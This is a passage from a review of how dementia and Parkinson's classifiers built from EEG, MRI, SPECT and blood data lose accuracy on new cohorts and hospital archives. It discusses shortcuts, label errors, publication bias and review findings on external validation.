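| Chile, first site | 19 / 27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Chile, second site | 38 / 30 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Turkey | 97 / 98 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 78 / 91 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The classifiers lost little or no performance at unseen centres despite the differences in equipment, partly because training on the other centres provided more data. For the second Chilean site, the training set grew from about 54 people to 410, which could have offset a loss from the change of centre. The only clear drop was at the Turkish centre, which had the most data of its own.

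Age may partly explain why the classifiers transferred well between these centres. Patients were older than controls at every centre, by 20 years in Brazil, and the brain's rhythms also slow in healthy ageing. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because the predictions still correlated with cognitive test scores after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. But in Turkey and Brazil, age alone would have separated patients from controls slightly better than the EEG classifiers trained elsewhere did.

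The cut-off transferred less well than the ranking of participants. At the first Chilean site, the AUC was almost the same with either classifier, but sensitivity fell from 54% to 21%. In Brazil, sensitivity rose from 63% to 86%, but specificity fell from 75% to 44%. A clinic using one of these classifiers unchanged could miss most of its patients or flag most healthy people, depending on its location.

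People with MCI were much harder to identify. In the Turkish participants, the AUC for separating them from controls was 0.68 with a classifier trained at the same centre and 0.57 with one trained in Colombia. In the Colombian participants, it was 0.52 with either classifier. Age may partly explain the 0.68, because the Turkish MCI group was eight years older than the controls. When Belloli and colleagues compared Turkish patients with MCI to those with Alzheimer's disease, who were nearly the same age, the AUC was 0.60.

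The study also included 40 people with frontotemporal dementia, which first damages the front and sides of the brain. When tested at a centre not used in training, classifiers separating it from Alzheimer's disease scored 0.48 in Argentina and 0.44 at the second Chilean site. They also scored poorly within each centre (0.42 and 0.54), so there was no useful performance to lose at a new one. Averaging over the scalp may have hidden differences between the front and back of the brain. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* reports an average accuracy of 75% for soundly validated studies separating frontotemporal dementia from normal cognition, but all of those studies used the same dataset. Belloli and colleagues had no groups with Lewy body dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), so their results do not show how an EEG classifier would perform on those diseases.

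### EEG in Parkinson's disease, and measures of movement

Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, studied 285 people from five American cohorts, most of them with Parkinson's disease. They trained a neural network on every combination of one to four cohorts and tested it on each cohort left out, for a total of 75 tests. Accuracy generally rose and varied less as they added cohorts. Adding cohorts also added people, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from more varied data rather than simply more data.

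The best accuracy on an unseen cohort was 94.1%. This figure probably comes from the smallest cohort, 17 people in South Dakota, because 16 correct out of 17 is 94.1%. If so, the 95% confidence interval is 73% to 99%. Thirteen of the 17 had Parkinson's disease, so classifying everyone as a patient would have been 76% accurate.

Rasmussen and colleagues emphasise that transfer between cohorts was asymmetric. Networks did well when tested on the South Dakota cohort and poorly on the San Diego cohort, but networks trained in San Diego did well elsewhere. They attribute this to differences in the distribution of the data. The proportion of patients could explain part of the asymmetry, because the study measured plain accuracy. Patients made up 76% of the South Dakota cohort, 67% of the Iowa and Oregon cohorts, where accuracy was intermediate, and 48% of the San Diego cohort. A network that classified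 most people as patients would produce the same ranking of accuracy. The network's internal representations were also enough to identify a recording's source cohort with over 90% accuracy in most tests.

Cross-cohort tests of movement are less common for Alzheimer's disease, and Huang and colleagues left gait out of the main categories of their 2026 review because fewer studies had tested it across datasets or devices. Wearable sensors have a problem similar to that of assays, since their readings depend on where on the body a person wears the device and how often it samples. In Parkinson's disease, readings also depend on when the patient last took medication, which can temporarily restore normal movement.

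### Comparing the losses

Most of these studies report an AUC or a C-index, which allows a rough comparison with brain scans.

| Measurement and task | Same cohort or centre | Other cohorts or centres |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and other data, Alzheimer's or normal (Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues) | 0.91–0.94 | 0.90–0.92 in AIBL, 0.69–0.72 in OASIS-3 |
| Blood, amyloid on PET (Zandi, trained in ADNI) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
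| Blood and other data, amyloid on PET (Liang and colleagues, Florida) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Blood, MCI to Alzheimer's dementia (Honey and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.81 in MEMENTO, 0.55 in AIBL |
| EEG, Alzheimer's or normal (Belloli and colleagues) | 0.74–0.83 | 0.72–0.82 |
| EEG, MCI or normal (Belloli and colleagues) | 0.52–0.68 | 0.52–0.57 |

Performance losses vary as much within one type of measurement as between types, so no type transfers reliably to new cohorts. No cohort is always easy or hard, either. AIBL was the easy external cohort for classifiers that used scans to separate dementia from normal cognition, but the hard one for predicting who would develop dementia, whether from scans or from blood. Parkinson's speech classifiers had some of the largest losses, but their balanced accuracies cannot be compared directly with the AUCs in the table because a misplaced cut-off lowers balanced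 accuracy but not AUC.

The blood models that transferred between ADNI and A4 had an advantage over most classifiers because both cohorts defined the outcome by an amyloid scan, so the label meant nearly the same thing in each, and p-tau217 is closely linked to amyloid. Models that predict dementia are harder to transfer because the outcome also depends on age, other illnesses and how long researchers follow people. For EEG, the difference between dementia and normal cognition was large enough to detect with different equipment. Training on data from several centres probably helped, and the age gap that these centres shared may have helped too.

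## Classifiers tested on routine hospital data

Most of the cohorts in the previous tests came from research projects, so researchers had chosen, measured and diagnosed even the external participants by a fixed procedure. Hospital archives, by contrast, contain scans that doctors ordered because a patient had symptoms. The scanners and settings vary, and the only diagnosis on file may be an administrative or billing code.

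### Patients, images and labels

Hospital patients have a wider range of diseases than research volunteers. Morin and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, studied patients at a specialist clinic in Paris whose diagnoses included Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia, several rarer degenerative diseases and depression. Classification based on hippocampal volume, measured by two automatic programs, had a balanced accuracy of only 46% to 71%. The hippocampus also shrinks in some of the other diseases, so a small hippocampus is weak evidence of Alzheimer's disease in such a clinic.

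At that clinic, the researchers had to exclude only seven of 282 patients because of poor images or failed processing. Image quality is much poorer in a general hospital archive. *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (2021) describes one that mixes research-quality scans with cropped images and scans so blurred by movement that the brain is unrecognisable. Some patients had also received gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes blood vessels and many tumours look brighter.

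Hospital records can miss dementia in patients who have it and record it in patients who don't. For example, a patient with dementia admitted with a broken hip may be coded only for the fracture. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* (Michopoulou, Prosser and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about two-thirds of people with dementia in the UK have a diagnosis. A comparison group of older patients without a dementia code will therefore include some who have dementia.

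### Contrast agent as a shortcut in Paris

*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (Bottani and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest warning about hospital data. The study compared classifiers' performance on ADNI with their performance on MRI scans from the shared archive of 39 hospitals in the Greater Paris area. It identified the hospital patients by their codes in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10).

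Bottani and colleagues found that differences in image quality and contrast agent use between the diagnostic groups in the training data raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. When they removed these differences, they described performance as "very poor". With or without them, performance was considerably lower than on ADNI. The classifiers were trained on hospital scans, so unfamiliar scanners cannot fully explain the gap.

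The imbalance probably arises because doctors often give contrast agent when they suspect a tumour or inflammation, but seldom when they suspect dementia. Patients with dementia may also find it harder to lie still. If 30% of dementia patients and 64% of other patients had received contrast agent, a classifier that detected only the agent would have a balanced accuracy of 67% (50% plus half the difference between the groups), without any information about the disease.

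More data from the same hospitals would not remove this shortcut. A test at another hospital might not expose it either, because doctors there probably use contrast agent for the same reasons.

Researchers can limit the problem by recording these features. The Paris archive's quality control grades contrast, motion and noise from 0 to 2, and a scan with a 2 on any of them counts as low quality. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* converts scans made with a contrast agent into images that look like scans made without one. This would remove the shortcut only if a classifier could not detect the conversion itself.

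### A memory clinic in Freiburg

Klöppel, Peter and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, had already found a large drop in performance at a single German clinic. They trained a support-vector machine on more than 1,600 scans to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia and healthy ageing. The scans came from ADNI, AIBL and four memory clinics, although Michopoulou and colleagues describe the classifier as trained on ADNI. None of the training scans came from the Freiburg scanner used for the test.

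| Comparison | AUC, training data | AUC, Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people against everyone else | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Alzheimer's disease against everyone else | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Frontotemporal dementia against everyone else | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The classifier separated healthy people from patients as well as before, so the new scanner had not made the images unreadable. What it could no longer do well was tell one dementia from another. (The loss was also small in the Dutch memory-clinic test by Bron and colleagues, where the controls had no measurable impairment.)

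Differences between the comparison groups probably explain much of the fall from 0.96 to 0.76. Most of the people without Alzheimer's disease in the training data were healthy. The Freiburg comparison group had about 34 people, of whom 18 were healthy volunteers, 12 had frontotemporal dementia and four had Lewy body dementia. If the AUC for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from the healthy volunteers was between 0.90 and 0.97, the AUC for distinguishing them from patients with the other dementias must have been about 0.5 to 0.6.

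The original 0.96 may also have been too high. The training scans of the rarer dementias came from very few machines, and Klöppel and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Recognising the scanner would not have helped in Freiburg, where everyone was scanned on the same machine.

Poor images and mixed disease seem to have mattered less. The clinic accepted people with past strokes, depression or alcohol abuse unless these fully explained their symptoms. When the researchers tested how well Alzheimer's disease could be distinguished from frontotemporal dementia, leaving out the 24 worst scans or the 34 patients with other brain damage made no substantial difference. But the frontotemporal group had only 12 patients, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

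Freiburg's patients were also unrepresentative of its referrals. Fewer than 30% of the 1,303 people screened entered the study, mainly because the others did not need an MRI. People with typical symptoms tended to have a quicker CT scan instead. The classifier was therefore tested on patients who were unusually hard to diagnose, and it might have done better if everyone screened had had an MRI.

### Hospital scans for training as well as testing

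If classifiers trained on research scans perform poorly on hospital patients, one remedy is to train them on hospital scans. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained on 17,076 scans made at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019. They tested on five datasets: newer scans from the same hospital, older and newer scans from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and older and newer scans from outside hospitals. The reported accuracy across all five was 90.2%, and the four datasets from other hospitals were external tests.

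The 90.2% accuracy applies to only 29% of the test scans. Leming and colleagues trained ten networks, averaged their predictions, and excluded every scan with average confidence below 90%. *Using AI to target Alzheimer's*, the Harvard Gazette's account of the study, gives the 90.2% figure but not the number of scans excluded. The published figures can also be used to calculate accuracy on the excluded scans.

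| Test scans | All scans | Scans kept | Scans set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 73.6% of 18,914 | 90.2% of 5,564 | 67% of 13,350 |
| Over 55, groups matched by age | 57.9% of 3,948 | 79.2% of 706 | 53% of 3,242 |

The age-matched groups were of equal size, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate. The networks were barely more accurate than that on four-fifths of these scans. Their 73.6% accuracy in the full sample is not impressive either, because about 71% of the project's images came from people without Alzheimer's disease, by the Harvard Gazette's counts. If the test sets had a similar mix, labelling every scan negative would have been about as accurate.

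The abstract reports 90.3% accuracy for Brigham and Women's Hospital, based on 31 age-matched scans. The 95% confidence interval is 75% to 97% if every scan came from a different person, and probably wider if some people were scanned more than once. Accuracy was 55.3% on all 293 age-matched scans from the same hospital and period.

The filter is reasonable, because a doctor can ignore the tool when it gives no answer for an unusual scan. But a hospital would need to know which patients receive an answer. Without age-matching, many of the confident predictions could simply be that younger people do not have Alzheimer's disease.

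Leming and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their network to remove information about age and ten other characteristics, including sex, religion and several scanner settings. One part of the network reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers, and another used them to predict the diagnosis and the 11 characteristics. The training favoured numbers that were useful for predicting the diagnosis but made the other characteristics look the same for everyone. Afterwards, the network could hardly predict any of the 11 from a scan.

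On unfiltered scans, the new network was no more accurate than an ordinary one, which scored 74.0% overall. Both scored 57.9% in the age-matched sample. After filtering, the new network scored 79.2% in that sample and the ordinary one 68.4%, but the new network had classified 706 scans and the ordinary one 1,238. A stricter filter might have raised the ordinary network's accuracy too. The 11 characteristics did not include contrast agent or movement, the kinds of shortcut that Bottani and colleagues found in Paris.

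The labels came mainly from prescriptions. Anyone who had taken one of four dementia drugs counted as having Alzheimer's disease, although doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for other dementias. An ICD-10 code was also enough. The paper gives this code as G35 (multiple sclerosis), probably a misprint for G30 (Alzheimer's disease). After excluding people with brain tumours, strokes or previous head injuries, the researchers used everyone else as the comparison group. A hospital could not assume that the results apply to the excluded patients.

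### Two British studies from 2026

Michopoulou and colleagues used SPECT scans, which show blood flow in the brain, from people referred to a cognitive disorders clinic in Southampton. They excluded nobody, not even the 13% who had had a stroke. They trained a logistic regression on 420 patients and tested it on 443 others whose scans the clinic collected prospectively. The AUC for Alzheimer's disease was 0.86, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 72%. About 69% of the patients the model flagged had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, compared with 41% of everyone tested.

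The model used only one measurement, blood flow in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. It had so few parameters that serious overfitting was unlikely with 420 patients. The comparison group was also appropriate for a clinic, because everyone in it had been referred with cognitive complaints.

The Southampton model's main weakness is its labels, because neurologists had seen a computer analysis of the same SPECT scan before writing the diagnosis. The model was therefore partly predicting how they would read the scan. Michopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the results. The Argentine PET study by Massaroli and colleagues had the same problem, and its AUC was lower in the group with independent labels. The Southampton model has not yet been tested outside its own clinic, but the researchers plan to test it at another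 hospital with different equipment.

Reel, Al-Wasity and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*, tried the harder task of predicting dementia one to six years before diagnosis. They used National Health Service (NHS) scans from Tayside and Fife in Scotland. The 518 participants were 259 people who later developed dementia and 259 controls of the same age and sex who did not. The controls had been scanned for other medical reasons, so they were a more realistic comparison than healthy volunteers.

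A support-vector machine reached an AUC of 0.71 and an accuracy of 66.8%. It identified 58% of the future patients and 75% of the controls. Brain changes are small so long before a diagnosis, and matching had removed the age differences that usually help classification, so these results do not necessarily mean that the classifier performs worse on hospital data than on research data.

Accuracy rose to about 80% on the 35% of scans for which the model was most confident, which implies about 60% accuracy on the rest. Matching also fixed the share of patients who later developed dementia at half. If that share were 5% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 11% of the patients the model flagged would develop dementia.

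Reel and colleagues tested performance only with nested cross-validation, a form of internal validation, though they describe it as robust across NHS scanners. The participants had also joined one of two research registers, one focused on diabetes. Of the 495 dementia patients with suitable types of scan, only 259 remained after checks on timing, image quality and brain lesions. A planned project, SCAN-DAN, will apply the method to a larger dataset from across Scotland.

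### How much of the loss comes from the labels

A classifier can be right about a patient and still lose a point because the hospital record is wrong. Let p be the share of people labelled as patients who really have the disease, and q the share of the comparison group who have it. If the label errors are unrelated to the scans, then

measured balanced accuracy = 50% + (p − q) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

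The same formula holds for the AUC, with 0.5 in place of 50%. Suppose a classifier has a true balanced accuracy of 88%, and that 80% of the patients labelled as having the disease actually have it, as do 5% of the comparison group. Its measured balanced accuracy would be about 79%, more than nine points too low, solely because some of the labels are wrong.

Errors of this size matter, but they cannot explain the Massachusetts result. For them to reduce 88% to 57.9%, p − q would have to be 0.21. Even if one in ten people in the comparison group had undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease, fewer than a third of the people labelled as patients would have it. Prescriptions for dementia drugs surely identify patients more accurately than that. Likewise, the codes in Paris would have to be almost unrelated to dementia to make an accurate classifier look very poor.

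Wrong labels can also harm a classifier during training. Large numbers of scans help average out random errors, but not systematic ones, such as when a clinic consistently records one type of dementia under the code for another.

As a check, Leming and colleagues trained the same kind of network to recognise a patient's sex, which hospitals record reliably. It was 85.7% accurate on unfiltered scans, so the images were good enough for the network to learn something from them. The researchers suggest that poor labels held back its performance on Alzheimer's disease. But sex may be easier to detect, since men have larger heads on average and the researchers had not aligned the scans to a standard brain.

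Freiburg provides the most direct evidence on labels. A panel of specialists had made the diagnoses, and the AUCs did not change when Klöppel and colleagues included only patients whose diagnosis PET supported. Errors in the test labels therefore probably explain little of the loss in performance, although the researchers suspect that inaccurate training labels limited the benefit of better test labels. The harder comparison and the possible scanner shortcut are more convincing explanations for most of the loss.

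More varied training data should help with some of these problems. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* found that training on a wider range of scanners and protocols improved performance on unfamiliar scans. But a classifier trained on more varied images still cannot learn to separate diseases that are missing from its training data.

### Tests with doctors

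An accurate classifier is useful only if it improves on what doctors already know. Quek, Fung and colleagues, in *Combining neuropsychological assessment and structural neuroimaging to identify early Alzheimer's disease*, concluded from a memory-clinic cohort that MRI measurements added little to reliable cognitive tests. Few classifier studies test for improvement over existing assessments, which is a more demanding standard than beating chance.

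The Freiburg study enrolled patients prospectively as they arrived, but the doctors did not use the classifier. The study compared the doctors' predictions with the classifier's for 28 people with MCI, 12 of whom developed dementia. After seeing the MRI, the doctors achieved an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the classifier. At its standard cut-off, the classifier identified only three of the 12. The group was too small to show which was better, and the study did not test whether doctors would have done better with the classifier's help.

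Other researchers have used existing cases to study doctors and classifiers together. *Radiological classification of dementia from anatomical MRI assisted by machine learning-derived maps* examined whether maps from a classifier could help with scans of 146 patients who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or depression. NeuronUP's *differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies based on ai on multimodal data* summarises another study, which tested whether a model might improve the judgements of 12 neurologists and seven neuroradiologists on 100 cases. Such experiments can show that a tool has potential, but not whether doctors would follow its mistakes in a busy clinic or whether patients would get the right diagnosis sooner.

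Answering those questions requires a study in which doctors diagnose new patients with and without the classifier, and a later assessment or biomarker test shows which diagnoses were correct. In 2015, Klöppel and colleagues called for research on how a classifier affects diagnosis, and in 2026 Michopoulou and colleagues still listed it as future work. BRAINIAC, a planned programme at ten NHS clinics, could include such a comparison.

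## What reviews of the published studies show

Researchers have tested few classifiers in a second cohort or a hospital. Several teams have reviewed the literature to find out how common such tests are and what accuracies the studies report.

### How many studies use a second cohort

The largest recent count is in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, which covers 278 studies published between 2016 and early 2026. Only 11 of them (4%) tested a model on an independent cohort. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* (Xia, Duffner and colleagues, 2025) covers 138 studies that combined at least two kinds of data, such as scans and cognitive tests. About 10% of these had external validation (the paper's table gives 13 studies, but its text gives 14).

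Even these low rates depend on what counts as external validation. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies that predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia. Of the 58 studies that developed a new model, it classed 11 as externally validated, but seven of those used only ADNI data. Researchers had trained these seven models on ADNI's dementia patients and normal participants, then tested them on its MCI group, which is closer to internal validation. Only the other four models, 7% of the 58, were tested in another cohort.

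External validation may be more common in other areas of medicine. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of research on repeated scans for any disease, found it in 23.5% of studies. However, about three in ten of the reviewed studies concerned Alzheimer's disease, and the review may have used a looser definition of external validation.

### Reliance on ADNI

*Machine learning of neuroimaging for assisted diagnosis of cognitive impairment and dementia* (Pellegrini, Ballerini and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 111 studies from 2006 to 2016. Of the 144 comparisons between diagnostic groups that it analysed, 120 (83%) used ADNI data. Of the 278 more recent studies, 58% used ADNI.

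Most of this apparent fall comes from the growth of EEG research, which usually relies on recordings from a single hospital. Pellegrini and colleagues included only studies of MRI and CT scans. Among the newer studies that used structural MRI, 146 of 199 (73%) still used ADNI. Only about 8% of the 278 studies used more than one dataset, so most of the EEG studies depended on data from one clinic instead of ADNI.

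### Mild cognitive impairment and other dementias

Many studies include people with MCI, but often for a purpose other than diagnosis. In Xia and colleagues' review, 89 of 138 studies predicted who would progress from MCI to Alzheimer's dementia, while 26 classified people by their current stage. Pellegrini and colleagues could extract accuracies from 89 studies. Of these, 67 compared Alzheimer's disease with healthy controls, 29 compared MCI with healthy controls, and only eight compared MCI with Alzheimer's disease.

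Studies that classify people into three or more groups are now common. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* lists 84 such studies among the 160 that used ADNI. Their reported accuracies are surprisingly high. Across all datasets, the median accuracy for three or more groups was 91.6% with one type of data and 94.0% with several. The medians for separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition were almost the same, at 91.2% and 94.8%. By contrast, the best entry in the CADDementia contest was only 63% accurate on three groups.

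Leakage could explain some of these results. Thirteen studies used MRI collections from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and 12 of them classified three or more groups. The median accuracy across the Kaggle studies was 97.6%. Public image collections do not always identify which images come from the same person, which makes it difficult to keep people separate in the training and test sets. (Wen and colleagues had found clear leakage in six of the 32 studies they checked.)

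Studies of dementias other than Alzheimer's disease remain rare. Pellegrini and colleagues found five among 111 studies. Xia and colleagues found that 13 of 138 studies tried to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from another dementia. That share is higher, but the two reviews had different entry criteria.

### The size of the loss

In Xia and colleagues' review, 11 studies reported an AUC for both the development data and an external dataset. The external AUC was lower in eight of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the 11 studies would show a fall about 11% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence that AUC generally falls on external data. Accuracy fell in three of the six studies that reported it.

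Xia and colleagues also extracted only the best-performing model from each study, so part of any fall in performance may be regression to the mean.

None of these reviews gives a pooled estimate of the loss for diagnostic classifiers. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* (Stephan, Brain and colleagues, 2026) includes a meta-analysis, but it covers models that predict future dementia. Pellegrini and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy because so many studies used the same volunteers. A meta-analysis normally treats studies as independent, so it would have counted many ADNI participants repeatedly and made the result look more precise than it was.

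Comparing accuracy across different studies does not reliably show how much accuracy a model loses in a new cohort. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, the median accuracy was 94.0% for ordinary cross-validation, 84.0% for nested cross-validation and 92.3% for external validation. The external median is less than two points below the ordinary cross-validation median and eight points above the median for nested cross-validation, a more careful internal test, probably because the studies differed in difficulty. Only 11 studies used nested cross-validation and 11 used external validation, and the medians mix easy tasks with hard ones. Many of the external tests also used cohorts with entry criteria and procedures similar to ADNI's.

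Vermeulen and colleagues' review shows how misleading such a comparison can be even for a single task. Their tables give an AUC or C-index for 36 internally validated models of progression from MCI to dementia, with a median of 0.86. For the four models tested in another cohort, the listed values are 0.73, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.92, which suggests a typical loss of about 0.1. However, two of those studies reported both an internal and an external C-index:

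| Training cohort | C-index, internal | C-index, external |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam memory clinic | 0.70 | 0.73 in ADNI |
| ADNI | 0.82 | 0.76 in Amsterdam |

Both models scored higher in ADNI, regardless of which cohort researchers had trained them on. ADNI's participants may have been easier to rank, in which case part of the fall from 0.82 to 0.76 is due to a harder test.

Externally validated models are also a selected group. Researchers may test only their most promising models on external data and may be less likely to publish failures, which would make the published losses in performance too small. Choosing a model for its unusually high internal score makes the losses too large. Reviews of published papers cannot measure either effect because they have no results from untested models or unpublished tests.

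### Accuracy and sample size

If small studies overstate accuracy, reported accuracy should fall as samples grow. Pellegrini and colleagues found little evidence of any relationship between accuracy and sample size in samples of 100 to 902 people, but they had excluded classification studies that validated their method on fewer than 100 people, where chance errors are largest. Xia and colleagues found that newer models generally used more participants and reported better performance.

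Vermeulen and colleagues' tables allow a comparison on one task. The 36 internally validated models can be grouped by how many people with MCI each study included:

| People with MCI | Models | Median AUC or C-index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.75–0.95 |
| 200–399 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.71–0.87 |
| 400 or more | 11 | 0.88 | 0.77–0.98 |

Performance falls and then rises again as sample size increases. Newer methods may have helped the 11 largest studies, since ten of them date from 2019 or later, compared with about half of the others. The review left out studies with fewer than 100 participants. It also left out models that combined several sources of data without improving on a single source, which removes some disappointing results at every sample size.

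Other reviews did find lower accuracy in larger studies. In *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease and MCI tended to fall as sample size increased. About 60% of the studies had fewer than 200 participants. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) found a steep decline in schizophrenia research. Some small studies reached 90% or more, but above about 50 people per group the highest accuracy fell steadily, to below 70% in studies with more than 150 per group. Within a single sample, by contrast, adding participants made classifiers more accurate.

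Flint and colleagues showed by subsampling that chance makes the results of small studies vary more in both directions. Chance alone therefore cannot explain why small studies report higher accuracy on average. Low results must also go unreported, or the classification task must be easier in small studies.

Publication bias removes low results, which can make reported accuracy decline with sample size even if all the classifiers are equally good. In the earlier example, teams tested classifiers with a true accuracy of 85% on 40 participants each, but because they published only scores of 90% or more, the average published accuracy was 92%. Teams with large samples that published everything would still average 85%.

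Small studies can also report higher average accuracy because more of them choose easier tasks, even if no one hides a result. Suppose that accuracy is 92% for separating dementia from normal cognition and 82% for predicting who will progress from mild cognitive impairment, whatever the sample size. If 80% of small studies but only 40% of large ones choose the easier task, small studies will average 90% and large ones 86%.

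*Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* gives some evidence that larger studies report lower accuracy. Across all disorders, the rank correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.32 (p = 0.02), where −1 would mean that every larger study was less accurate than every smaller one. The correlation was 0.02 among schizophrenia studies but −0.42 (p = 0.05) among autism studies. Because the correlation among autism studies was stronger than in the combined data, pooling different disorders cannot fully explain the negative correlation.

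Schnack and Kahn favour a third explanation, that small samples are more uniform. A small study can apply strict entry criteria and recruit people who live nearby, while a large one usually has to relax its criteria or recruit over a wider area. If patients and controls differed on a brain measurement by an average of 2.56 standard deviations, a cut-off midway between the two averages would be 90% accurate. In a more varied sample with the same average difference but 1.5 times the spread within each group, accuracy would fall to 80%. The small study's result would be correct for the people it recruited but too high for a broader population.

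Uniformity among participants may also explain why the reviews disagree. Most of the studies in Pellegrini and colleagues' review used ADNI, whose volunteers meet the same entry rules, so a larger sample from that cohort doesn't add much variety. In fields where each team recruits its own patients, larger samples are more likely to include different kinds of people.

One result for Alzheimer's disease fits all three explanations. *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found an average accuracy of about 96% in datasets that researchers had collected themselves, compared with 92.5% for diagnosis in ADNI. The self-collected datasets were small and came from single centres. The studies also differed widely in their aims. One of the highest accuracies, 99.4%, was for distinguishing mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition from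 healthy mice.

### Ratings of the risk of bias

Reviewers often use a checklist to rate the risk that a study's design has distorted its results. QUADAS-2, a checklist for diagnostic studies, covers how researchers selected patients, how they ran the test under study (the index test), how they established the true diagnosis (the reference standard), and whether the timing of the tests or patients missing from the analysis could have affected the results.

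Pellegrini and colleagues used the QUADAS-2 checklist and rated most of the 111 studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias. Yu and colleagues used the same checklist and rated 61% of the studies they reviewed as high risk for patient selection, because of poor reporting or unrepresentative samples. They rated the risk from the reference standard as unclear in 76% of studies and high in none.

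The reviews covered different studies, but their inclusion criteria and the reviewers' judgement probably also contributed to the contrast. Pellegrini and colleagues excluded small studies and those with too little detail to replicate, then assessed the rest using only the seven criteria they considered most relevant. *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review that used a version of the checklist for AI, rated all nine of its studies as low risk for patient selection. It rated seven as high risk for the index test because they lacked external validation.

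Vermeulen and colleagues used PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models that also covers statistical analysis, and rated all 62 studies at high risk of bias in the analysis. Common reasons were having too few participants for the number of candidate predictors, not explaining how missing data were handled, and not reporting a measure of calibration, which only nine studies did. Many studies also included only people with complete data or follow-up, who may differ from those who drop out.

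PROBAST's sample-size standard is hard to meet. It requires at least 20 people who develop the outcome for every candidate predictor. A study of 400 people with MCI, 160 of whom progress to dementia, could therefore include only eight candidate predictors. One study in the review started with more than 1.8 million measurements from each person's scans. A high risk-of-bias rating is a reason to distrust a study's reported accuracy, but it does not show how wrong that figure is.

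### Six kinds of generalisation

A count of externally validated studies treats every new dataset as the same kind of test. Huang and colleagues instead divide generalisation into six kinds, according to what changes between training and use:

| Kind | What changes |
|---|---|
| Technical | Scanners, electrodes, microphones or recording procedures |
| Population | Age, sex, education, language, ethnicity or other illnesses |
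| Site | Hospital, region or type of care |
| Clinical task | The diagnostic question, such as dementia or normal, MCI or normal, or progression from MCI |
| Temporal | Diagnostic criteria and data over the years, or length of follow-up |
| Workflow | Missing tests, different operators or changes in clinical practice |

They found that most studies tested only technical generalisation, and that fewer tested whether a model worked at another site. The other four kinds have received much less attention. The seven models in Vermeulen and colleagues' review that were trained on dementia and tested on MCI within ADNI show generalisation to a new clinical task, but provide almost no evidence about how a model would perform at a new hospital.

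Huang and colleagues selected 83 studies that had tried to make models cope with differences between datasets, so typical studies probably test even fewer kinds of generalisation. The finding describes the field only roughly, because a single reviewer carried out the search and a few of the 83 studies covered general EEG classification and eye tracking, not dementia.

The six kinds also overlap in practice, because moving a model from ADNI to a Dutch memory clinic changes the scanners, patients and type of care at once.

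## Evaluation practices that reveal whether an accuracy will hold

Researchers can detect leakage and some shortcuts with the data they used to build the classifier. They need data from elsewhere to test how accurate it is with different patients, equipment or diagnostic labels.

### Separating people and choices

A sound evaluation keeps all of a person's scans or recordings in either the training set or the test set, even if their diagnosis changes. In *MVMGNN*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on ADNI scans but kept each person's scans together only within a diagnostic label. They report 743 participants, but their three diagnostic groups add up to 908, presumably because some people's diagnoses changed. A person's MCI scans could therefore be in the training set and their later dementia scans in the test set. Recognising that person's brain would push the network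 towards the earlier diagnosis, which would be wrong for the later scans, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the accuracy, but the test set did not consist entirely of new people.

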